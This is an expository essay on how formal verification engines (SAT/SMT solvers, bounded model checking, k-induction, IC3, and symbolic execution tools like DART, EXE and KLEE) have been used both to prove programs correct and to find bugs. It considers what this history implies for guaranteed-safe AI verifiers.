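# Verification engines as bug finders, and what the precedent implies for guaranteed-safe AI

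## How can one engine both prove a program correct and find its bugs?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish that hardware or software behaves as its designers intend. A test shows what a system does on one input, while a verification tool analyzes a description of the system, such as its source code or circuit design, and is meant to reach a conclusion about every input. The field goes back to the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to attach logical statements, or assertions, to points in a program and derive formulas from them that, if proved, would establish that the program is correct. Programs now do much of the proving. They include solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true, and model checkers, which explore the states a system can reach.

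Hoare expected assertions to be used for proofs. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalls that when he left university life and joined Microsoft Research in 1999, he was surprised to find developers evaluating assertions during overnight tests instead, so that an error would show up close to where it occurred. Solvers have also come to be used for finding bugs. In *SAGE*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2012) described a Microsoft tool that used a solver to find inputs that expose security bugs. The tool had given the solver more than a billion constraints, which they reported was the largest use of any solver of its type up to then.

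Such cases suggest that, in general, engines that researchers built for proof have been used most to search for inputs that make systems fail. Checking the record would settle whether this is true, and of which systems.

The answer matters for guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals in which a verifier would check an AI system against a safety specification. The check would be relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Would these verifiers, too, be useful mainly for finding failures?

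### One formula, two answers

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Write P(x, y) for "the program, run on input x, produces y", and S(x, y) for "y is acceptable, given x". The program is correct if S holds wherever P does:

```
for all x, y:   P(x, y) implies S(x, y)
```

A claim about all inputs is false exactly when some input breaks it. So the program is correct exactly when no values of x and y satisfy this:

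```
P(x, y)  and  not S(x, y)
```

An engineer gives the second formula to a solver. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no input can make the program violate its specification, so the program is proved correct. If it returns "satisfiable", it also returns values that make the formula true, including a value of x that is a failing input, or counterexample. The engine runs the same way in both cases, and the engineer learns from the result whether it has proved the program correct or found a bug.

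### A bug in the middle

Binary search looks up an entry in a sorted list by inspecting the middle one, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. One line computes the middle:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

Here `low` and `high` are the first and last positions still in play, and the division drops any fraction. The specification is that `mid` must lie between them. With the surrounding code guaranteeing that 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the formula for the solver is:

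```
     0 ≤ low  and  low ≤ high               (what the line may assume)
and  mid = (low + high) / 2                 (the program runs as written)
and  not (low ≤ mid  and  mid ≤ high)       (the specification fails)
```

In school arithmetic, the problem of finding two numbers whose average falls outside them has no solution. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986) contained a binary search that Bentley had proved correct and then tested, but Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it had a bug. Bloch had written the version in Java's standard library, which contained the same bug for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

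The trouble is that a computer's integers are not the integers of school arithmetic. A Java `int` has 32 bits and stops at 2,147,483,647, and a sum past that limit wraps round to the negative end. Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, put the midpoint line to a solver with 32-bit numbers, under the same assumption about `low` and `high`, and checked whether the addition could overflow. The solver returned an assignment:

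```
low  = 1073741832
high = 1107296257
```

The true sum is 2,181,038,089, about 34 million more than the integer type can hold, so it wraps to −2,113,929,207. Half of that is −1,056,964,603, so the program tries to read the list about a billion places before its beginning. The assignment satisfies all three lines of the formula above because both numbers are legal and positive but their computed average is negative.

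The repair is to halve the distance between the positions before adding:

```
mid = low + (high - low) / 2
```

Only the middle line changes, and now no assignment satisfies the formula. Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the difference `high - low` lies between 0 and `high`, so it fits in 32 bits. Adding half of it to `low` gives at most `high`, so nothing overflows and `mid` stays in range, which contradicts the last line. Erkok also ran the repaired version. The tool found no overflow, and it returned "Q.E.D." for a stricter specification, that `mid` equals the average as 64-bit arithmetic would compute it. That result covers about 2.3 × 10^18 pairs of positions, which would take more than seventy years to test at a billion pairs a second.

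A tester who drew `low` and `high` at random from the full range would probably have found this bug within a few tries, without a solver, because about half of all permitted pairs trigger it. The bug survived because people tested with the lists they had, and it needs a list of roughly a billion entries, a size Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s.

Other overflows occur on very few inputs. *CBMC* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) gives a C function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer by flipping the sign of negative inputs. Of 4.3 billion possible inputs, it fails only on −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart is too large by one. The paper's model checker for C programs, also called CBMC, turned the function and a no-overflow check into a formula with 221 true/false variables, and a solver found a satisfying assignment in about four milliseconds.

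### What the solvers decide

That last formula went to a SAT solver. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not", decides whether some choice of values makes it true, and returns that choice if one exists. Program arithmetic can be written this way because a 32-bit number is 32 true/false variables, and addition is a fixed set of logical relations among them. With n variables there are 2^n possible choices, and the problem is in principle intractable. In practice, solvers rule out whole regions of choices at a time. De Moura and Bjørner (2011) reported in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that solvers could already handle hundreds of thousands of variables.

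An SMT solver extends a SAT solver to formulas about integers, arrays, fixed-width machine numbers ("bit-vectors") and other data. De Moura and Bjørner show how the two parts of an SMT solver divide the work, using the formula "not (a ≥ 3), and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)". The SAT solver treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as unrelated true/false variables and tries making the first false and the second true. A second component, which handles arithmetic, rejects this combination because any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3, and it adds that fact to the formula. The SAT solver runs again, finds no assignment that satisfies the formula, and returns "unsatisfiable".

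The engineer has to choose the arithmetic, and that choice can reverse the answer. The formula for the faulty midpoint is unsatisfiable over ideal integers but satisfiable over 32-bit vectors. De Moura and Bjørner use the same bug to argue for bit-vectors, noting that setting both positions to 2^30 triggers it. Someone who reasons with ideal integers gets a valid proof that doesn't apply to real computers, which is roughly what happened to Bentley.

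### Soundness, and running out of time

A verifier is sound if it never declares a system correct, relative to its model and specification, when it is not. Its verdict therefore depends on both. Bentley's case shows what a wrong model can do, and a missing specification is worse. When Kroening and colleagues first ran CBMC on the absolute-value function, they requested no checks. The tool generated zero conditions to verify and printed "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL", a verdict that was sound but told them nothing. Hoare concedes that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself".

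Soundness concerns only a tool's "correct" verdicts, so a sound tool can still raise false alarms, reporting violations that cannot occur. Judging by the scoring rules of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, researchers in the field consider a wrong proof worse than a false alarm. Tools gain 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported bug, and lose 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*).

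The competition also shows that a tool can be better at proving programs correct than at finding their bugs, or the reverse, even though the two tasks are logically the same. In the 2026 SV-COMP rankings, the verifier UAutomizer placed first at proving C programs correct and third at finding their bugs, while Symbiotic placed first at finding bugs and outside the top three at proving correctness.

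Often a verifier runs out of time or memory before proving the program correct or finding a bug. It then returns "unknown", which scores zero points in SV-COMP (Beyer 2024, *Software Verification and Witness Validation*). How much an unknown result matters depends on what the engineer wanted.

A proof has to cover every case, so if one query never finishes, the program remains unproved, however long the search has run. Finding a bug takes only one satisfiable query. A query that times out wastes some computing time and may miss a bug, but the user can drop it and try another part of the program, and any failures already found are still valid. A tool that is useless for proving a large program correct can therefore still be worth running on it every night.

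### Proof, bounded proof and testing

Each test shows only whether a program works on one input. Godefroid (2011), in *Tests from Proofs*, quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the existence of bugs but never their absence, and adds that exhaustive testing is an exception. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for most programs. A JPEG reader that accepts files of up to 1,000 bytes has about 2^8000 possible inputs, and running one test per second for the age of the universe would cover fewer than 2^60 of them.

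A single formula can represent a huge set of inputs, which is why checking the repaired midpoint took one query instead of seventy years. Godefroid points out that if a test generator handles such formulas without error and covers every path through a small program, it has verified the program. Hoare came to call setting testing against proof his "basic mistake", since both add to the evidence that a program works.

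Bounded proof lies between them, and it exists because of loops. The midpoint line runs once, so a formula can describe it completely. A loop may run any number of times, but a formula has a fixed length. Bounded model checking therefore copies out the body of each loop n times and uses a solver to search for a violation within those n rounds.

*Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to another verifier for C, lists three possible verdicts. If the formula is satisfiable, the program is faulty. If it is unsatisfiable and the loops cannot run for more than n rounds, the program is correct. If it is unsatisfiable but the loops might run longer, the verdict is "unknown", because the program is safe for n rounds but could still fail in a later one.

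Kroening and colleagues have an example where a bounded proof becomes a full one. Their binary search works on a list of 16 entries, and six copies of the loop are enough. CBMC confirms both that no access falls outside the list and that the loop never needs a seventh copy. (The result covers those properties and no others. The comparisons in their listing suit a list in descending order. On an ascending list the function would miss entries that are there, and CBMC would report the same success.)

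Kroening and colleagues also give an example program, a few dozen lines long, that repeatedly takes and releases a lock. Its assertions catch it taking a lock it already holds or releasing one it does not. The number of rounds has no useful limit. CBMC finds nothing wrong with a bound of one, but with a bound of two it returns a run that violates an assertion. An engineer who had stopped at one would have had a true bounded proof about a faulty program. They therefore describe the use of their tool on programs with unbounded loops as "bug hunting only".

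## What did model checkers gain by searching for short failures instead of proving correctness?

Bounded model checking began in hardware design as a retreat from complete proof. A circuit stores its state in one-bit latches and moves to a new state at every tick of its clock. The first model checkers, in the early 1980s, visited the reachable states one by one and checked each against the specification. If no state violated it, the circuit was correct. But n latches allow up to 2^n states, and *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) puts the limit of this approach at a few million states, which a circuit with only 22 latches can have.

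The next generation of model checkers represented sets of states as formulas. If a two-bit system can reach 01, 10 and 11, for instance, the formula "v1 or v2" covers all three. The checker starts from the set of initial states and repeatedly adds every state that the circuit can reach in one more step. If a bad state appears, the checker prints a counterexample. If a round adds nothing new without a bad state appearing, the set is complete and the circuit is correct. Because the number of states is finite, the procedure always ends with one of these results, provided the computer has enough memory.

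### Why binary decision diagrams explode

Model checkers stored these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are a kind of flow chart. Each node tests one variable and has one exit for true and one for false. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at "in the set" or "not in the set". The software merges nodes whose remaining tests are identical, so for a given order each set has exactly one diagram. The checker can therefore test immediately whether two sets are equal, and it uses this test to determine when to stop.

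BDDs let model checkers handle systems with 10^20 states and beyond, but a BDD's size depends heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. For example, a BDD can represent the set of states in which two 32-bit registers hold the same value. If it tests the first bit of each register, then the second bit of each, and so on, it only has to track the current pair of bits and needs only 96 nodes. If it tests all of one register before the other, it needs a separate node for every value the first register can hold, and about 13 billion nodes in total.

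Engineers therefore spent a lot of time looking for good variable orders, by hand or with slow automatic reordering. For some functions, such as multiplication, every order gives a diagram of exponential size. In practice, BDD-based checkers could handle only a few hundred latches.

### Unrolling the circuit

According to Biere and Kröning's *SAT Based Model Checking*, the capacity of BDDs had stalled by 1997, and Edmund Clarke, a co-inventor of model checking, hired Armin Biere and Yunshan Zhu to try SAT solvers instead. They struggled for ten months. Then, over lunch with Alessandro Cimatti, who was in Pittsburgh for an AI conference, the group realized that researchers in AI planning, who also used SAT solvers, did not care about completeness. A planner searches for a plan up to a fixed number of steps and raises the limit if there is none. The group worked out the theory for doing the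 same with circuits in an afternoon.

The method appeared in 1999, when Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, showed how to write "the circuit fails within k steps" as a single formula. Write I(s) for "s is an initial state", T(s, s') for "the circuit can move from s to s' in one step", and B(s) for "s is bad":

```
     I(s0)  and  T(s0,s1)  and ... and  T(s(k-1),sk)    (a run of k steps)
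and  ( B(s0)  or  B(s1)  or ... or  B(sk) )             (with a failure in it)
```

Each of s0 to sk is a separate copy of the circuit's variables, so the formula grows with the size of the circuit and the number of steps, not with the number of states.

A two-bit counter is small enough to work through by hand. It has a high bit h and a low bit l, starts at 00, and must never reach 11. At each step the bits change as follows:

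```
l' = not l
h' = h xor l        (true if exactly one of h and l is true)
```

For k = 0 the formula requires 00 to be a bad state, which it isn't. For k = 1 the transition rule fixes s1 as 01, and still neither state has both bits true. An engineer who keeps raising k gets these answers:

```
k = 0:   00                   unsatisfiable
k = 1:   00, 01               unsatisfiable
k = 2:   00, 01, 10           unsatisfiable
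k = 3:   00, 01, 10, 11       satisfiable
```

The counterexample at k = 3 has minimal length because the solver had already ruled out every shorter one. A short run is easier to follow when debugging the circuit. The unsatisfiable answer at k = 2 is only a bounded proof. The formula has no copy of s3, so the solver would give the same answer for a counter that never fails.

This counter has only one possible run. A real circuit also has inputs, which the formula leaves free at every step, so the solver has to find a sequence of inputs that makes the circuit fail.

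According to Biere and Kröning, industry embraced bounded model checking immediately, while academics had reservations about its incompleteness. Yet the 1999 experiments already included proofs. Biere and colleagues chose examples on which BDDs were known to do badly, including a 16-bit multiplier. The multiplier finishes in a known number of steps, so a bounded check covers all of its behavior. The better of two BDD-based checkers ran out of memory at the ninth output bit, while a SAT solver verified all sixteen in 18 minutes. They also deliberately introduced a bug into an arbiter circuit. On the largest version, a BDD-based checker took 24 minutes to find the failure, while the SAT solvers took a second or less.

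### What the first industrial trials found

Biere, Clarke and colleagues (1999), in *Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking*, tested SAT-based search on a processor that Motorola was designing, rather than on circuits chosen because BDDs handled them badly. They checked 20 assertions about five blocks of control logic. The BDD-based checker SMV had an hour for each assertion and finished only one. In the other 19 runs, it was still building the BDDs for the circuit's transitions when time ran out. The SAT solvers found counterexamples to 12 assertions, each in under a second and within two steps of the initial state.

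All 12 counterexamples appear to have been false alarms. Biere and colleagues had left the inputs to each block unconstrained, and when they checked with the designers, they learned that the counterexamples relied on inputs the rest of the chip would never send. Of the other eight assertions, four were fully proved. Three of these were true in every conceivable state, and one was true at the start and preserved by every transition. For the remaining four, the solvers found no violations within limits of between 4 and 10 steps. These eight results carry over to the real chip, because the rest of the chip can only rule out runs, not add new ones. The study is good evidence that SAT solvers were fast, which is what it set out to measure. But it found no bugs, and the results Motorola could have relied on were proofs, full or bounded.

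In *Benefits of Bounded Model Checking at an Industrial Setting* (2001), Copty, Fix and colleagues at Intel thought that earlier comparisons of SAT-based and BDD-based model checkers had been unfair to BDDs. Those comparisons had matched bounded SAT-based searches against unbounded BDD-based ones, and had used tuned SAT-based tools but BDD-based tools that no expert had tuned. To compare the two more fairly, they built a SAT-based checker called Thunder, adapted Intel's BDD-based checker, Forecast, to bounded search, and ran both on 17 problems from real designs.

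| | Thunder (SAT), default settings | Forecast (BDD), default settings | Forecast, tuned for each circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems finished, of 17 | 14 | 10 | 17 |
| Time on circuit 4 | 1.9 seconds | 6,189 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Time on circuit 13 | 195 seconds | over 3 hours | 1,586 seconds |

With default settings, Thunder did far better than Forecast. After Forecast was tuned, neither was clearly better, though the test problems favored Forecast because most came from its own collection of solved cases. Copty and colleagues concluded that the gain was in productivity, because Thunder didn't need an expert to find a good variable order first. Thunder could also handle larger circuits. When they removed the simplifications that engineers had made by hand, Thunder still took under ten minutes to solve a problem with 6,832 latches and inputs, which became a formula with 121,786 variables.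 They considered such problems far beyond any BDD-based checker and did not run Forecast on them.

Their data also help separate the effect of limiting the number of steps from the effect of looking for failures. Each failing circuit came in two versions, one with just enough steps to fail and one with one step fewer. For circuit 8, Thunder took 46 seconds to find the failure at step 28 and 53 seconds to show that there was none within 27 steps. On all 14 circuits it finished, the two times were within a factor of four of each other, and neither version was always faster. Searching for a failure was not much faster than proving its absence over nearly the same number of steps, so the limit on steps, rather than the search for failures, made the problems tractable.

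That limit matters when failures lie deep. *Finding Bugs in an Alpha Microprocessor Using Satisfiability Solvers* (Bjesse, Leonard and Mokkedem, 2001) describes work at Compaq that aimed to find bugs "rather than to prove their absence", since a design under development has plenty. For a failure 25 steps deep, a SAT solver took 85 seconds and SMV took more than 17 hours. At 144 steps the gap was narrower, with the SAT solver taking 3 hours and SMV 12. Biere and colleagues estimated in a 2003 survey that bounded model checking usually could not get past about 80 steps in a reasonable time. Intel engineers later ran into the same limit, and in *An Experience of Complex Design Validation* they describe using a "semiformal" method to find important bugs that many weeks of simulation had missed and that lay too deep for bounded model checking.

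### How a solver learns from its mistakes

Simply trying assignments and backtracking would have been hopeless on formulas of this size. The technique that made them manageable is conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver takes its formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause is a set of alternatives joined by "or". These four, adapted from the 2003 survey, are enough to show how it works:

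```
C1:   not a  or  b
C2:   not a  or  c  or  e
C3:   not b  or  d
C4:   not c  or  not d
```

Suppose they belong to a larger formula that also contains the variables f and g.

1. Decide: the solver guesses that e is false, then that f is true, then that g is true. None of this forces anything in the four clauses. It then guesses that a is true.
2. Propagate: with a true, C1 can only hold if b is true. With a true and e false, C2 can only hold if c is true. With b true, C3 can only hold if d is true.
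3. Conflict: C4 needs c or d to be false, and both are true.
4. Learn: the solver traces c and d back through the clauses that forced them and arrives at two guesses, "a is true" and "e is false". The guesses about f and g played no part. It adds a new clause, "not a or e", which rules out that combination for good.
5. Jump back: the solver drops its guesses about a, g and f in one go and returns to the point where it had only guessed that e is false. The new clause now forces a to be false, and the search goes on from there.

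A solver that only backtracked would switch a to false and continue. If it later had to change f or g, it would try a = true again and hit the same conflict, up to once for each of the four combinations of f and g. With 30 irrelevant guesses in between, it could hit that conflict about a billion times.

If a conflict arises when no guesses are left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the learned clauses form a proof of that. So the learning that speeds up the search for a failure also builds the proof when no failure exists.

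João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced clause learning and the backward jumps in their SAT solver GRASP in 1996. The jumps were already used in other kinds of constraint solving, and according to the 2003 survey, they let SAT solvers handle tens of thousands of variables for the first time. Chaff, which a group at Princeton released in 2001, ran the same loop much faster. It gives each variable a score, raises the score when the variable appears in a newly learned clause, and lets old scores decay, so the solver favors variables involved in recent conflicts when it guesses. This rule was about ten times faster on average than an earlier one that recounted the unsatisfied clauses before every guess. Chaff also watches only two alternatives in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false.

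Biere and colleagues compared the solvers on 13 IBM designs with known bugs. GRASP found 8 of the bugs, and a version that IBM had tuned for bounded model checking found 10. Chaff found all 13 without tuning, and the slowest took just over six minutes.

### Did bounded model checking drive the solvers?

GRASP grew out of work on circuits, though it cannot have been prompted by bounded model checking, which came three years later. Marques-Silva's 1995 thesis was about satisfiability problems in switching circuits, and engineers were already using SAT to generate tests for manufactured chips.

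It is harder to say whether bounded model checking produced the ideas in Chaff, a SAT solver that came out two years after the method. Biere and Kröning, one of whom co-invented bounded model checking, say the method encouraged investment in SAT research. Its users certainly worked on solvers. Besides IBM's tuning of GRASP, Intel's Thunder ran on a solver from the University of Genova with a guessing rule designed for bounded model checking. But Chaff's general-purpose improvements beat the tuned version of GRASP on exactly the formulas IBM had tuned it for. It seems most likely that better solvers made bounded model checking practical, and that the method then gave solver builders industrial users and a supply of hard formulas.

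Researchers disagree about how much solvers have improved since then. Sakallah and Marques-Silva have argued that SAT solving has had no major breakthrough in performance for nearly two decades. Biere (2023) ran competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on the same machines and the same formulas to show that solvers keep getting faster. The two positions are compatible if the gains have come from many refinements of CDCL rather than a new central idea.

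### Proof returns on the same engine

Some engineers need more than an unsatisfiable answer for k steps. When they split a large proof into modules, for example, they use each module's result in proving the others, so one missed counterexample can invalidate the whole proof. Researchers therefore looked for ways to extend bounded answers to complete ones while still using the SAT solver.

Suppose a designer repairs the two-bit counter by changing the rule for the high bit:

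```
l' = not l
h' = h and not l
```

It now alternates between 00 and 01 and never reaches 11. The old step from 10 to 11 is still in the circuit, but nothing leads to 10.

One way to get a proof is to find a large enough bound. If every reachable state can be reached within d steps, a check for k = d covers them all, and an unsatisfiable answer is a full proof. This d is the circuit's completeness threshold for properties of this kind. It is 1 for the repaired counter, but it is hard to compute for a large circuit. The formula for it has to express that for every long path there exists a shorter one to the same state, and SAT solvers do not handle that mixture of "for every" and "there exists". A solver can find the longest path that never repeats a state, which gives a safe overestimate, but this can be too large to be useful. In a system where every state leads directly to every other,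 any state can be reached in one step, yet a path without repeats can pass through every state.

K-induction avoids the threshold. Ordinary induction shows that the initial state is good and that a good state never leads to a bad one. On the repaired counter the second part fails, because 10 is good and leads to 11, even though 10 is unreachable. With k-induction, the solver searches for a longer run of good states, starting anywhere, that ends in a bad one. In a run of two good states followed by 11, the second state would have to be 10, but no state leads to 10, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The first two states of the real run, 00 and 01, are also good, so the property holds forever. Mary Sheeran and colleagues added the condition that no state in the run may repeat, because otherwise an unreachable state that can loop back to itself would make the proof fail at every length. Intel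 later added induction to Thunder and verified control circuits from the Pentium 4 that were orders of magnitude larger than traditional model checkers could handle.

In *Applying SAT Methods in Unbounded Symbolic Model Checking*, Ken McMillan kept the older procedure, in which the checker adds reachable states until there are no more, but stored the sets of states as clauses and computed them with a modified SAT solver. In 2003 he found a way to get such sets from bounded model checking itself. When a bounded formula is unsatisfiable, the solver's proof shows why the circuit cannot fail in those steps. McMillan's method, interpolation, extracts from that proof a formula about the state after the first step. The formula is true of every state the circuit can be in at that point, and false of every state from which it could fail in the remaining steps.

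For the repaired counter with k = 2, one such formula is "h is false". It is true of 00 and excludes 11, and the counter never moves from a state where h is false to one where h is true. Together, these facts prove that the counter never reaches 11, however long it runs, although the solver derived "h is false" from a formula about only two steps. In larger circuits, the checker must repeat the process from the new set of states until the set stops growing, and it raises k if the set is too large.

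Aaron Bradley's IC3, from 2011, avoids unrolling by sending the solver many small queries, each about a single step. On the repaired counter, the solver reports that 10 leads to 11. IC3 then checks whether any state it has not ruled out leads to 10. None does, so it rules out 10. It then tries to rule out similar states for the same reason, and is able to exclude every state in which h is true. This is much like clause learning, except that IC3 uses a potential failure to learn a fact about which states the circuit can reach. When the circuit's transitions preserve all the facts IC3 has collected, those facts form the proof.

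### The solvers and model checkers of 2025 and 2026

Annual competitions show how well these engines now do at both tasks. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best single-processor solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. It found satisfying assignments for 173 and proved 154 unsatisfiable, and each proof counted only after a separate program had checked it. The 2026 winner, which combined the solver Kissat with a tool that exploits symmetries, solved 276 formulas from a different set, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), written by the research group behind the winning parallel solver, Mallob. Mallob solved 300 on 32 cores in at most 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores in at most 200. *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (University of Freiburg, 2026) reports that Biere, who developed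 Kissat with collaborators, received an award from the competition in July 2026 for open-source solvers on which many winners have been based.

Hardware model checkers now have to justify their answers too. Under the competition rules described in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a tool that reports a failure must supply a run that a simulator can replay, and a tool that reports a proof must supply a "witness circuit" for another program to check. In the 2025 competition, tools spent 900 hours on problems in the basic format, and checking their certificates took 33 hours. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports errors in 9 of 992 certificates for proofs and 23 of 833 certificates for failures.

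The winner on basic safety problems, rIC3, combines IC3, bounded model checking and k-induction. It solved 274 of 330 within an hour each, finding 99 failures and proving 175 correct. That ratio depends partly on which problems the organizers picked, so comparing tools on the same problems is more useful. The organizers also ran BtorMC, a reference checker that works by unrolling. On 310 problems about circuits with memory arrays, BtorMC found 53 failures and the winner, Pono, found 55, although BtorMC used one processor core and Pono could use 16. Pono also proved 110 circuits correct, compared with 13 for BtorMC.

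## How does symbolic execution turn a constraint solver into a test generator?

Bounded model checking puts every run of up to k steps into one formula, whereas symbolic execution gives the solver a smaller formula for each path through the program. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) described a system at IBM that ran programs on symbols instead of numbers, so a variable could hold an expression such as x + 3. When the program reaches an "if" that could go either way, the tool follows both branches and records what each one requires of the input. The conjunction of the requirements along a path is its path constraint, and any input that satisfies this constraint sends the program down that path.

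Take a program with one 32-bit input, x:

```
y = x + 3
if y == 13:  abort
```

After the first line, y holds x + 3. The "if" then splits the run in two:

```
x + 3 ≠ 13     the program ends normally
x + 3 = 13     the program aborts
```

Given the constraint for the aborting path, the solver immediately returns x = 10. A random input has one chance in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) of hitting the abort. Even without a solver, a machine that runs a million tests a second could try every input in 72 minutes. But if the abort also required a second 32-bit input to have one particular value, trying every pair would take more than 580,000 years, while the solver would have one more equation to satisfy.

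King's own example was a binary search. Run on an array of five unknown entries and an unknown target, it has eleven paths: five where the target matches an entry and six where it falls between or outside them. Those eleven cases cover every possible content of the array. (The program had the same midpoint line as Bentley's, but King's definition of the method assumed integers of unlimited size, so it could not have exposed the overflow.)

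King pointed out that if a program has a written specification and finitely many paths, following every path and proving the program correct are "exactly the same process". Most programs have infinitely many paths because they contain loops, and proving them correct requires someone to supply assertions about each loop, as in Floyd's method.

King's system, EFFIGY, reused the formula-handling machinery from a program verifier he had built earlier, and it could still attempt proofs. King thought proof looked like the ultimate way to make programs reliable, but he expected testing to be easier to put to use in the short term. The conditions in a path constraint come straight from the program, whereas the assertions in a proof have to come from someone who understands the problem the program solves. Boyer, Elspas and Levitt had similar aims for *SELECT* (1975), which they described in their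 abstract as a compromise between automated proof and ad hoc debugging. So the move from proof to testing was deliberate, and it happened long before solvers were fast enough to make the method practical.

### Code the solver cannot model

Early symbolic executors were static, meaning that they analyzed a program without running it. Godefroid (2012) used one line of code in a lecture to show where this fails:

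```
if (x == hash(y)) error();
```

A solver generally cannot reason about how a hash function scrambles its input, so a static tool can't find values of x and y that reach the error. Calls to the operating system or to libraries cause the same problem, because the tool may have no usable description of what they do. If the tool stops at a branch it can't solve, it misses every bug beyond that branch. If it assumes that both directions are possible, it may raise false alarms.

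Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART* (2005), got around this by running the program for real and collecting constraints along the way. On the line above, their method works like this:

1. Run the program on random inputs, say x = 7 and y = 42. Suppose hash(42) comes out as 567. The program takes the "not equal" branch.
2. Record the condition for that branch. Since the solver can't handle hash(y), use the value that the run produced, which gives x ≠ 567.
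3. Negate the condition and solve it. The answer is x = 567, with y left at 42.
4. Run the program again on these inputs. It reaches the error.

The program has already computed the hash and x is free to vary, so the solver only needs to set x to the result. This would not help with "if hash(y) == 567", where the tool would have to find a y that hashes to 567.

Replacing an expression with an observed value makes the search incomplete. The constraint x ≠ 567 is right only when y is 42, and a later run that changes y may take a different path from the one DART predicted. DART compares each run with its prediction and starts again from new random inputs if they differ. It also records whether it has ever made such a replacement. If the search ends without a bug or a replacement, DART has run every path and so proved, as Godefroid and colleagues show, that no input can reach an abort. After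 a replacement, DART can no longer prove this, and it keeps trying inputs until someone stops it. The bugs it reports are real in either case, because the program actually failed when DART ran it. Mixing concrete and symbolic values thus made DART less able to prove programs correct but let it find bugs in code that static tools couldn't handle.

DART took seven runs and less than a second to find the failure in a small air-conditioning controller that fails only when it receives message 3 and then message 0. Random testing, which had a one in 2^64 chance of generating those two messages, found nothing in hours. In a harder trial on oSIP, an open-source internet telephony library with about 30,000 lines of code, DART crashed 65% of the library's roughly 600 public functions, each within 1,000 runs.

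That figure overstates what DART found. Most of the crashes came from passing a function a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing, and the library's documentation didn't say whether callers were allowed to do that. The false alarms in the Motorola trial had a similar cause. Godefroid and colleagues could not tell how serious the crashes DART found were, and admitted that reading the code would have revealed most of them. But when they looked more closely at a few of the functions, they found that a message of more than 2.5 megabytes could crash the parser, which might have let an attacker shut down telephony software remotely.

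*EXE* (Cadar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2006) lets the user mark some bytes of memory, such as an incoming network packet, as symbolic. Operations on ordinary values run as usual, while operations on symbolic values become constraints. In five test programs, between 8% and 42% of the executed statements were symbolic, so most of them ran without the solver. DART finishes one run before planning the next, but EXE splits the running program in two at a branch and pursues both copies. Before each risky operation, such as a division or a memory access, EXE checks whether any input on the current path could make that operation fail.

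Cadar and colleagues built a solver for EXE, called STP, that translates constraints into a SAT formula at the level of individual bits, so it handles overflow correctly. One bug EXE found was an overflow similar to the midpoint bug. Linux checked that a network filter stayed within a packet by testing whether `offset + len` was small enough. With an offset of 2,147,483,647, the sum wraps round to a negative number and passes the test, which lets the filter read far outside the packet. EXE found four errors in that code and two in FreeBSD's equivalent, which many skilled programmers had inspected. A million random tests of the FreeBSD filter followed only 131 distinct paths and reached 57% of its code, coverage that EXE matched with 75 tests.

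### Path explosion

A program with n "if" statements in a row, each testing a different byte of input, has 2^n paths. Ten such statements give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion.

The number of solver queries grows in the same way. EXE makes two queries at each "if", one for each direction. One path arrives at the first "if", two at the second, four at the third, and so on:

```
2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n-1))  =  2 × (2^n − 1)
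```

For 20 statements that is about 2.1 million queries. Nearly all of them are repeats, because whether the twentieth byte can be positive does not depend on the other nineteen. EXE removes unrelated constraints from each query and looks up the remaining ones in a cache, which cuts the number of queries sent to the solver to 2n, or 40. The program still has about a million paths to run.

Branches in real programs are less independent than this. In four of EXE's five test programs, both directions were possible at fewer than 20% of the branches that depended on symbolic input. In the fifth, a server that assigns network addresses, the figure was 53%. The search for bugs depends on many small proofs. Each time the solver finds that a direction is impossible, it has proved that no input on that path can go that way, so the tool can drop the whole branch.

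Even so, the growth is steep. DART's developers tested a 400-line implementation of a security protocol with a known flaw, letting it receive more and more messages:

| Messages | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | no attack |
| 2 | 85 | no attack |
| 3 | 6,260 | no attack |
| 4 | 328,459 | attack found, after 18 minutes |

The "no attack" results are bounded proofs for that model of the attacker. Adding one more message multiplied the number of runs by 17 to 74. DART then found an attack on a version that was supposed to contain the fix, exposing a bug the code's author hadn't known about. Two years later, Godefroid acknowledged in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* (2007) that running every possible path does not scale to large, realistic programs.

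### How KLEE decides where to look

In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler redesigned EXE on the assumption that the search would usually run out of time. Their tool, KLEE, aims to reach every line of a program and check every risky operation along the way.

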